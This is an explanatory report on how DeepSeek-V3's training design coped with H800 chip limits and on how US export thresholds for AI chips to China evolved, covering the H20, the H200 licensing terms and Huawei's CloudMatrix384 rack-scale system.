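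Each expert layer sends tokens out to their experts (dispatch) and brings the results back (combine). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1, so a chip that did one after the other would spend about half its time waiting.

DeepSeek addressed this with a schedule called DualPipe. It splits each layer's work on a group of tokens into four steps: attention, dispatch, the experts' calculations and combine. It then pairs the forward pass of one group with the backward pass of another. While the first group's tokens travel to their experts, the chip computes for the second group, and then the groups swap roles.

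DualPipe also feeds groups into the pipeline from both ends, which shortens the time that stages spend waiting for work at the start and end of each training step. With $p$ stages, a common older schedule wastes $(p-1)(F+B)$, where $F$ and $B$ are the times for one group's forward and backward pass. DualPipe wastes

$$\left(\frac{p}{2}-1\right)(F\&B + B - 3W)$$

where $F\&B$ is the time for an overlapped pair and $W$ is the part of the backward pass that computes weight gradients. If $F$ is 1, $B$ is 2 and $W$ is 1, sixteen stages waste 45 units of time under the older schedule and at most 14 under DualPipe. In the actual training run, this waiting took up about 2 seconds of each 20-second step.

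The overlap requires each H800 to store two copies of its share of the model and to use 20 of its 132 processing blocks for communication instead of arithmetic.

### Sending each token to at most four servers

DualPipe can hide traffic only if the traffic takes no longer than the computation, so DeepSeek also restricted which experts a token can use. Eight servers share each layer's experts, with 32 on each server. For each token, the router adds up the two highest expert scores in every server, keeps the four servers with the highest totals, and picks the token's eight experts from those. The sending chip transmits one copy of the token to each chosen server, where NVLink passes it on to the chips that hold the chosen experts.

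Dispatch uses one byte per number and combine uses two, so a round trip to one server moves 7,168 × 3 = 21,504 bytes. At the network's effective 40 GB/s, the traffic for one token is:

| How the chip sends a token | Copies between servers | Bytes out and back, one layer | Time, one layer | Time, 58 layers, forward and backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy for each expert | 8 | 172,032 | 4.3 µs | 0.50 ms |
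| One copy for each server, no limit | 5.3 on average | about 114,000 | 2.8 µs | 0.33 ms |
| One copy for each server, at most four | 4 | 86,016 | 2.2 µs | 0.25 ms |

Zhao and colleagues calculate that going from eight servers to four halves the traffic, but eight is the worst case. If the router picked experts at random, they would be in 5.3 servers on average (the middle row), so the limit itself typically saves about a quarter of the traffic. The rest of the saving comes from sending only one copy to each server. For simplicity, the table treats every server as remote, although some experts will be in the token's own server.

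Forwarding all eight copies within the servers over NVLink at 160 GB/s takes about 1.1 microseconds per layer. This is half as long as the traffic between servers takes, and the two happen at the same time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which uses the network's nominal bandwidth of 50 GB/s, calculates that a token could use up to 13 experts in four servers without any extra communication time.

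The traffic also has to be even, since one overloaded expert would hold up all the others. DeepSeek adds a small adjustment to each expert's score when the router chooses among them, lowering the adjustment when the expert has too many tokens and raising it when it has too few. The usual method, an extra term in the training loss, can make the model worse if the term is too large.

Unlike DualPipe, the four-server limit is part of the model. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with its experts grouped by server, and that grouping remains even when the model runs on a machine with a different layout.

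### Eight-bit training and a format that lost

DeepSeek ran most of the training's matrix products in FP8 and used it for dispatch too, which halves that traffic compared with 16-bit numbers.

The tensor cores of the H100 generation keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up products of 8-bit numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moves each partial sum to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units after every 128 products and continues the addition there in 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss with this method stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

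Zhao and colleagues also tried their own format, LogFMT, which stores the logarithms of numbers. With 8 bits, it gave better training accuracy than either standard FP8 format in tests on models with about 7 billion weights. But the chips were too slow at logarithms and exponentials, and combining the conversion with communication could have added 50–100% in overhead. DeepSeek dropped the format because of these hardware limits, even though it had worked in tests, which makes it a small but well-documented example of Hooker's hardware lottery.

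### A smaller key-value cache

The last major choice, multi-head latent attention (MLA), mostly affects how cheaply the finished model runs. Instead of storing separate keys and values for each attention head, DeepSeek-V3 compresses each token's vector $h_t$ into a much shorter vector $c_t$, from which it can compute the keys and values of all 128 heads:

$$c_t = W_{\text{down}}h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K c_t, \qquad v_t = W_V c_t$$

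In each layer the model stores only the 512 numbers of $c_t$ and another 64 that carry information about the token's position. At two bytes per number, the cache for one token across all 61 layers is (512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes. Full keys and values for 128 heads of 128 numbers each would take about 4 million bytes.

The chip doesn't have to rebuild the keys each time it reads the cache. Apart from the position numbers, a token's score for a query $q$ is $q \cdot (W_K c_t)$, which equals $(W_K^T q) \cdot c_t$. The chip can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with the compressed vectors. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on decode speed, describes the same shortcut for the values.

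Zhao and colleagues compare the cache with those of two models that already save space by having several heads share keys and values:

| Model | Cache per token (KB) | Cache for 128,000 tokens (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 328 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 | 66 |

An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the difference largely determines how many long conversations a cluster can serve at once. DeepSeek-V3 also has a small extra module that predicts the token after next. The main model accepts 80–90% of these predictions, so it generates text 1.8 times as fast.

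### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists the chip time for the official training run:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training on instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

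The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and its experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries, since it covers only chip time. Renting the same 2,048 chips for a whole year at that price would cost about $36 million.

Others often repeat the figure without these exclusions. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares $5–6 million with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o and calls DeepSeek cost-efficient. In January 2025, DeepSeek's claim that its free assistant ran at a fraction of rivals' costs triggered a global sell-off in technology shares, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

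The reported hours are believable. At 250 billion FLOP per token, they imply that each chip averaged about 39% of its peak 16-bit speed, and most of the matrix products ran in FP8, which has twice the peak speed. But DeepSeek is the only source for the hours and the chips it used, and some reports have claimed that it also had smuggled chips.

### What DeepSeek asked chipmakers for

DeepSeek also used its experience to tell chip designers what it needed. Zhao and colleagues make many requests, most of them about moving data:

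- Separate hardware for communication, so that a chip's processing blocks can stick to arithmetic, and a single network that covers links both within and between servers.
- Tensor cores that add up 8-bit products more precisely and apply the scale of each small block of numbers themselves.
- Circuits that convert or compress numbers while they are on their way between memory and the chip, or across the network.
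- A way to give some traffic priority. At present, fetching cached keys and values from a server's main memory can delay tokens on their way to experts.
- Network switches that copy a token to several destinations and steer traffic around congested routes.
- Better detection of hardware errors that silently corrupt results.
- Memory stacked directly on the processor.

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips already apply scales to small blocks in hardware. DeepSeek deserves little credit for this feature, because NVIDIA announced it before the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* came out.

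Zhao and colleagues also estimate how much text generation would speed up with faster links between chips. With 32 tokens per chip and a 50 GB/s network, expert traffic limits DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user, even if communication and computation overlap perfectly. With the 900 GB/s links of NVIDIA's GB200 rack, the limit would be about 1,200. They haven't tested this, and real systems would be slower.

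### Which choices can be traced to the rule?

Zhao and colleagues present the first three choices in the table below as ways of coping with the H800's limits. The export rule caused some of those limits, but the H100 had the others too.

| Choice | Limit it addresses | Does DeepSeek's paper link it to the H800? | Does an H100 have the same limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | NVLink bandwidth | Yes | Much less so, with 2.25 times the bandwidth |
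| DualPipe | Expert traffic between servers | Yes | Yes |
| At most four servers per token | Network much slower than NVLink | Yes | Yes, with a wider gap (9:1 instead of 4:1) |
| FP8 with more precise sums | Arithmetic speed, memory and traffic | Only to the H100 generation as a whole | Yes |
| Multi-head latent attention | Size of the key-value cache | No | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic per token | No | Yes |

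Only the first choice clearly follows from what NVIDIA changed. The four-server limit saves traffic on the network between servers, and the rule didn't slow the network cards. Sending one copy to each server and forwarding it within the server would have been even more attractive with the H100's faster NVLink.

Zhao and colleagues also say that each server has eight network cards to compensate for the slower NVLink. That wasn't unusual either. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, lists nine network cards in NVIDIA's standard A100 server.

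The slower NVLink may have influenced the other choices indirectly. With faster links, DeepSeek might have used tensor parallelism within each server and relied less on spreading experts across servers. Only a comparable training run on H100s could show how much the slower links hindered training, and DeepSeek hasn't published one.

### Did the controls fail, or did they work?

Some people think the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become more efficient. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has made a similar argument about Chinese technology in general. *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* (Lim, 2025) reports his view that open-source design and better chip packaging let China get around the restrictions.

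DeepSeek-V3 supports part of this argument. DeepSeek adapted its training to slower links between chips, and it says its model was comparable to the leading closed models of the time. But DeepSeek-V3 isn't a good test of whether chip controls in general can work, because the H800 had the same arithmetic speed for AI as the H100. The 2022 rule effectively restricted only the links, and both the chip designer and the model designer found ways around it.

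There is also evidence that export controls did hold DeepSeek back. Its network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". They don't say which policies or how many chips they would otherwise have bought. Money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for everything and DeepSeek wasn't looking for other investors. By then, companies such as Google, Meta and xAI had clusters with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

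These two views are compatible, because a shortage of chips can push a developer to use each chip more efficiently and still leave it with less computing power than it wants.

A third view is that DeepSeek would have made most of these improvements anyway, and its history supports this quite well. In 2021, before the rule existed, it built a cluster of 10,000 A100s, using the cheaper version that plugs into an ordinary server slot. At first the chips had no NVLink, and each server had one network card for its eight chips. An and colleagues report that this version did matrix multiplication at about 83% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard servers, and that the cluster cost half as much as a standard one. To cope with the slow links, they wrote software that adds up gradients on the servers' CPUs while the GPUs keep computing. It moved 6.3–8.1 GB/s between servers, compared with 1.6–4.8 GB/s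 for NVIDIA's library on the same machines. So DeepSeek was already accepting slow links to save money and overlapping communication with computation to make up for them.

But when language models became important, DeepSeek added 600 GB/s NVLink connections between pairs of these chips, partly to use tensor parallelism. This suggests that DeepSeek would have used tensor parallelism on the H800 if the chip's links had been faster.

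Similar architectures also appeared for reasons that had little to do with the rule. DeepSeek-V2 had already combined mixture of experts with MLA, but it came out in 2024, so the export controls could have influenced it too. Stronger evidence is that companies that could buy any chip they wanted also used mixture of experts. Mistral had already done so in Mixtral, and *LIMINAL* notes that Meta's Llama 4 does too.

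DeepSeek published the model's weights, communication software and FP8 routines, so its competitors can now use these methods. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) describes a way to add MLA to existing transformers, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how Huawei adapted DeepSeek's models to its own hardware. An American company with 100,000 H100s can use the same methods with far more chips and faster links than DeepSeek had. DeepSeek's efficiency lowered the cost of reaching a given level of ability, but having more computing power is still an advantage.

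Most plausibly, DeepSeek was already inclined to economise, the slower NVLink affected how it divided the model between chips, and supply restrictions kept its cluster small. The rule probably affected DeepSeek more by limiting how many chips it could get than by changing each chip.

A stricter link limit would have been harder to avoid, but the Bureau would have had to set it below about 100 GB/s, instead of 600, to slow the traffic between servers that DeepSeek worked so hard to hide. That traffic used network cards that carry 50 GB/s in each direction. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link test and adopted thresholds based on arithmetic speed and chip area, which also covered the H800. Its reason, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training.

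## The H20 and the performance thresholds in US export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), sets no limit on links, although the Bureau stated in one of the rule's replies to public comments that it was keeping the link parameter. In its announcement, the Bureau said it had dropped the parameter because of public comments, recent changes in technology and its analysis of the first rule's effect on national security.

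### How the rule scores a chip

The rule gives each chip a total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations, so TPP is the same product of speed and bit length as in the 2022 rule. As before, a chip's TPP is the highest result across its number formats, excluding speeds that depend on skipping zeros.

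The H100's 16-bit and 8-bit speeds both give a TPP of about 15,800, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the chip's speed. On newer chips such as Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, it can more than double the speed. Blackwell Ultra therefore scores highest on its 4-bit speed, and Rubin scores 4,000 × 16 = 64,000 at 16 bits but 17,500 × 8 = 140,000 at 8 bits. A limit on TPP is therefore stricter for chips that specialise in short numbers, even if the buyer's models don't use short numbers.

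The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimetres. The Bureau added it to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a company cut the H100's 814 mm² design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the old limit of 4,800, and the four together would match an H100. But each would still have the H100's performance density of about 19, and the rule restricts chips that dense if their TPP is 1,600 or more.

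For data-centre chips going to China, the two measures combine as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | A licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | To notify the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |
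| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | To notify the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| Anything lower | | No licence under these thresholds |

The lower thresholds are hard to avoid with a chip made from a single piece of silicon. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need an area of more than 1,500 mm² to get its density below 1.6, and current lithography machines can print at most about 858 mm² in one exposure. So 2,400 is effectively the TPP limit for selling a single-piece chip without notification. A designer could still make very small chips with a TPP just under 1,600, and ten of them would roughly match an H100. But the buyer would have to connect all ten, and the links between chips are much slower than the wiring inside them.

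Chips for other uses, such as gaming, are exempt below a TPP of 4,800. NVIDIA's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300. NVIDIA made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with about 11% fewer cores, which brought it under the limit.

### A chip that fits just below the thresholds

NVIDIA responded mainly with the H20, a data-centre chip built from the same silicon design as the H100. The H200, which NVIDIA sold without restriction in the United States, has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory.

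| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 148 | 989 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 |
| TPP | about 15,800 | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Links to other chips in the server (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 16-bit FLOP per byte of memory bandwidth | about 300 | 37 | 206 |

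The H20's TPP of 2,368 is less than 1.4% below the 2,400 threshold. Its performance density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold only because the chip is so large. A chip with the same TPP and a die smaller than 740 mm² would have required notification. This combination is hard to explain unless the H20 was designed around the rule.

For the H20, NVIDIA cut the H100's arithmetic speed by 85% but increased its memory bandwidth by 19%. The H20 therefore reaches its peak arithmetic speed at 37 FLOP per byte of memory traffic, compared with about 300 for the H100. NVIDIA also restored the full link speed that the H800 had lost. The 2023 rule didn't restrict memory bandwidth or link speed.

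Pretraining is well above both figures, so the arithmetic units limit its speed. Matching DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s if both kinds of chip reached the same share of their peak speed. The H20 can draw 400 watts and the H800 700, so the H20s would also need nearly four times as much electricity. They might come somewhat closer to their peak, since slower chips with fast links spend less time waiting for each other. Even so, the rule clearly succeeded in making this kind of training more expensive.

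### Why long answers favour the H20

Decode is much less of a problem for the H20. The table shows the roofline estimate for a server with eight chips running a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, assuming its conversations need as much cache as Llama 3 70B's. The server handles as many conversations at once as its memory can hold.

| Eight-chip server | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read a 4,000-token prompt | 0.035 s | 0.24 s | 0.035 s |
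| Tokens written per second, conversations of about 4,000 tokens | 18,000 | 17,000 | 28,000 |
| Tokens written per second, conversations of about 128,000 tokens | 560 | 680 | 840 |

These figures are upper limits that leave out the traffic between chips and the arithmetic in attention. The H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H100 to process a prompt. An H20 server can hold more than 500 short conversations at once, and with a batch that large, arithmetic is the limit. It can hold only 16 long conversations before the cache fills its memory. Memory bandwidth is then the limit, and the H20 generates about a fifth more text than the H100. The H20 overtakes the H100 at roughly 4,000 to 5,000 tokens per conversation.

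When NVIDIA designed the H20 in 2023, most chatbot answers were a few hundred tokens long. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), write out intermediate steps before they answer, which can take thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. Decode then takes up a larger share of the chip's work, and each conversation needs more cache. Both changes make memory bandwidth more valuable relative to arithmetic.

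Training a reasoning model also involves a lot of decode, which took nearly 70% of the time in the reinforcement-learning runs that *EfficientRollout* examined. If decode took the same share of the time on an H100 and was limited entirely by memory bandwidth, the same run would take about 2.6 times as long on an H20, compared with 6.7 times for pretraining. A developer could shorten the run further by using H20s to generate the model's attempts at problems and faster chips to update its weights.

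The H20's advantage depends on the model, however, and DeepSeek's own models don't suit the chip especially well. Their compressed cache serves 128 attention heads at once, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic with every byte it reads. For each earlier token, a layer reads 576 numbers (1,152 bytes) and does about 279,000 FLOP, or 242 FLOP per byte. That is under the H100's break-even point but far above the H20's, so attention on an H20 is limited by arithmetic and runs at less than a fifth of the H100's speed. An operator can avoid this by giving each chip in a server 16 of the heads, which reduces the arithmetic to about 30 FLOP per byte, but every chip then has to read the whole cache. A model designed for the H20 would probably use a larger cache and less arithmetic.

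### Controls on memory

US officials first restricted memory as a component. In December 2024 the Bureau began to require a licence to export high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. The rule covered memory stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre, which included every type of HBM then in production. This made it harder for Huawei and other Chinese companies to build accelerators, because they relied on HBM from abroad. But the rule didn't cover memory that a chipmaker had already mounted beside a processor, so NVIDIA could continue to sell the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of HBM.

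In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Intel told its Chinese customers that a chip needed a licence if it had at least 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s of both together. The H20's memory bandwidth was nearly three times the memory limit. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

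This closed the gap that the 2023 thresholds had left, but three months later, in July 2025, the administration reversed its policy and told NVIDIA that it would grant licences for the H20. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

By then, Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of the H20. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the chip. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained back doors, but the authorities urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20. NVIDIA's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

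### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the much faster H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The Bureau now reviews licence applications for China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

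The new thresholds include memory bandwidth, but they are far higher than the old ones. The H200 has less than 80% of the permitted TPP and bandwidth. The Bureau seems to have set the limits to fit the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Blackwell Ultra exceeds both limits. A chip with half its arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth would be well under the bandwidth limit, at 4,000 GB/s. Its 16-bit speed would give a TPP of 20,000, just under the limit, but its 4-bit speed would give 30,000. Whether a cut-down Blackwell qualifies could therefore depend on how fast its 4-bit arithmetic is.

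The definition of memory bandwidth covers HBM and cheaper kinds of working memory, whether or not they are in the same package as the processor, so a designer can't avoid the limit by moving memory elsewhere. Any memory traffic that an exporter doesn't count as link bandwidth must count as memory bandwidth. Exporters must also report link bandwidth, memory capacity and power consumption, but the policy doesn't limit any of these. A designer could therefore add as much memory capacity as the buyer wants.

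The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the policy took effect, and exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- The total TPP of a product's exports to China can't exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the country.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, and confirm that the chips don't exceed the stated specifications.
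- The buyer must screen its customers and keep military users from getting access to the chips, including remotely.

The first two conditions prevent NVIDIA from repeating what it did with the H20. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so the 50% limit would allow no exports of it. NVIDIA can still choose which American products to offer, but it no longer gains from designing a chip just below a threshold. This is probably the policy's best feature as a control, though the limit of 21,000 is very generous compared with the original 4,800.

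The policy covers only exports from the United States, and shipments from elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States, where the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff (Outlook India, *Nvidia Stops H200 Chip Shipments to China After Jensen Huang's Exit*).

### Why few H200s reached China

Licences alone didn't get many chips into China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. Sales picked up later in the year, but around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reports cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped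 US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

On 17 November 2026, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China" (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100, H20 and H200. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, NVIDIA had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2% of its revenue. It didn't disclose how much of this came from the H200.

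Kress gave no reason for stopping the shipments. Beijing's restrictions are one plausible explanation. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before NVIDIA stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Political pressure in Washington is another plausible explanation. Huang had resigned the week before, after media reports linked him to a suspected Chinese spy. NVIDIA's board reinstated him later that month.

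### The AI Overwatch Act

The Bureau can loosen its thresholds as easily as it tightens them, and Congress has been trying to limit that freedom. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). As introduced in the House, the bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before it approves certain chip exports to China. Congress could then block the licence with a joint resolution, but this would rarely stop a sale that the president wanted, because he could veto the resolution.

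Later versions added an outright ban. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

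The Bloomberg reporter Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, wrote that the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed agreed on 3 December to include all three bills in the final defence bill. Both houses still had to pass it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the AI Overwatch Act now has a good chance of becoming law.

Accounts of the ban differ. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. Lau and colleagues, who wrote a few days earlier, describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The ban Eastland describes would turn the administration's current refusal to sell Blackwell chips into law, but wouldn't itself cover the H200. The bill also has provisions on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, which a Commerce Department rule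 began to address in November.

### Should the United States sell reduced chips to China?

Supporters of sales want Chinese companies to stay dependent on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a Bureau statement that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang makes the related argument that excluding NVIDIA gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against a ban.

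The argument has some technical support. Engineers have to rewrite programs such as FlashAttention for each new kind of chip, so a Chinese developer that can buy NVIDIA's chips has less reason to pay for a version that runs on Huawei's. If the developer does pay for a Huawei version, it then has less reason to switch back to NVIDIA.

Opponents reply that the chips would give China computing power it could use for AI and for its military. The H20 was poor at training the largest models, so it was a reasonable compromise if the main worry was who could train them. That compromise looks worse after the arrival of reasoning models, because the number of long answers a country can generate now affects both what its models can do and how quickly developers can improve them. The H200 was an older chip, but NVIDIA hadn't reduced its performance, so a Chinese buyer could use it for training as effectively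 as an American buyer.

Much of the disagreement is about whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Huawei could make as many chips as Chinese companies want, each H200 would take a sale from it, and China's total computing power would grow by less than the computing power of the imported chips. If Huawei can't, because it lacks HBM or factory capacity, it will sell everything it makes anyway, and imports would add to China's computing power without costing Huawei much revenue. The December 2024 memory control makes the second scenario more likely, so the argument for selling H200s is weaker while that control works.

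Beijing held back H200s that Washington had already approved, which showed that it will protect Huawei's market even when the United States allows sales. This undercuts the claim that American restrictions are what protects Huawei. But Beijing may be refusing the chips because it believes imports would slow its own chipmakers, which would support Huang's argument. It could also fear relying on a supplier that Washington might cut off again.

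For either side, the number of chips matters at least as much as the speed of each one. A buyer can make up for the H20's slow arithmetic by using about seven times as many chips, if it can obtain and power them. The 50% cap in the January 2026 policy limits quantity, but the limit rises with NVIDIA's American sales. It allowed the Commerce Department to approve nearly 880,000 chips in four months, about 430 times as many as DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3.

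## Huawei's CloudMatrix384 and machines the size of a rack

When a buyer replaces one fast chip with many slower ones, their combined performance depends heavily on the network that connects them. Google, NVIDIA and Huawei now design chips and network together and sell or rent whole machines, in which dozens or thousands of chips share one fast network. Huawei calls such a machine a supernode.

### Why mixture-of-experts models need a large fast network

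DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in nearly every layer. Suppose a chip is generating answers for 96 users at once, one token per user at each step. Sending each of the 96 tokens to 8 experts makes 768 transfers per layer, so the chip has to send data to almost every chip that holds an expert. All the other chips do the same, a pattern engineers call all-to-all communication.

Spreading the experts over more chips increases this traffic but saves memory bandwidth. Each expert has about 44 million weights per layer, which an H800 can fetch in about 13 microseconds if they are stored in 8 bits. With 96 users per chip, the expert arithmetic takes at least 2 milliseconds per decode step however many chips share the work. The time for fetching weights depends on how many experts each chip holds:

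| Chips sharing the experts | Experts per chip | Tokens per expert | Time to fetch expert weights, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 96 | 6.1 ms |
| 64 | 4 | 192 | 3.1 ms |
| 256 | 1 | 768 | 0.8 ms |

Going from 32 chips to 256 shifts the limit from memory to arithmetic, but a slow network can cancel the gain. Only eight H800s share a fast network, so when DeepSeek spreads its experts over 144 of them for decode, most of the traffic goes through network cards that carry 50 GB/s in each direction. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, 72 chips can exchange data at 900 GB/s in each direction, 18 times as fast. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* attributes the rack's lead in running large mixture-of-experts models to this network. Even so, spreading 256 experts over 72 chips leaves three or four on each, and using more chips means relying on the slower network again.

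### Three ways to connect the chips

The NVL72 connects its chips through 18 switch chips, so data passes through only one switch between any two chips. The cables are copper, which works over only a metre or two at these speeds, and this is one reason the fast network ends at the edge of the rack.

Google connects its TPUs in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip links to six neighbours and the edges wrap around. Neighbours connect without a switch, so the torus can grow to thousands of chips, and it suits training methods in which chips pass partial sums around a ring. It is less suited to all-to-all traffic, because a message between distant chips uses bandwidth at every hop. Google's 2025 chip, Ironwood, can send about 600 GB/s in total across its links. In a torus of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, a message to a random chip takes three hops on average, so each chip can send at most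 about 200 GB/s of all-to-all traffic. In a full pod of 16 × 24 × 24 chips, the average is 16 hops and the limit falls below 40 GB/s. Operators can avoid this by keeping each copy of a model within a small part of the pod.

Like NVIDIA, Huawei connects its chips through switches, but its CloudMatrix384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in 12 racks, with four more racks for the switches. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a 2025 paper by Huawei and the Chinese AI cloud company SiliconFlow, reports that bandwidth between chips in different servers is less than 3% lower than between chips in the same server.

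| | NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | Google Ironwood pod | Huawei CloudMatrix384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 9,216 | 384 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (PFLOP/s) | 180 | about 21,000 | about 290 |
| Memory capacity (TB) | 13.4 | about 1,770 | 49.2 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 576 | about 68,000 | about 1,230 |
| Link bandwidth, both directions (TB/s) | 130 | about 11,000 | about 270 |
| Power (kW) | about 145 | nearly 10,000 | about 560 |

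NVIDIA lists 360 PFLOP/s for its rack, but that figure assumes sparsity. The Google column is based on Google's own specifications. Huawei's arithmetic figure follows from the efficiency figures in its paper. The figures for Huawei's memory bandwidth, links and power, and for the power of NVIDIA's rack, are estimates that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published in April 2025.

One Ascend 910C has only about 30% of the arithmetic speed of one GB200 chip. With more than five times as many chips, Huawei's machine has 1.6 times the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's rack and about twice the memory and link bandwidth, but it draws nearly four times as much power. It therefore uses about 2.4 times as much electricity for the same amount of arithmetic. GB200 racks with the same total arithmetic speed as one CloudMatrix384 would draw roughly 325 kilowatts less, saving about $230,000 a year at 8 cents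 per kilowatt-hour. Such machines cost millions of dollars, so the extra electricity matters less for its cost than for the demand it adds where grid capacity is scarce.

The network is expensive too. According to the paper, CloudMatrix384 has 448 switch chips, more than one per accelerator, while the NVL72 has one for every four. It also needs thousands of optical connections, because copper can't reach across 16 racks.

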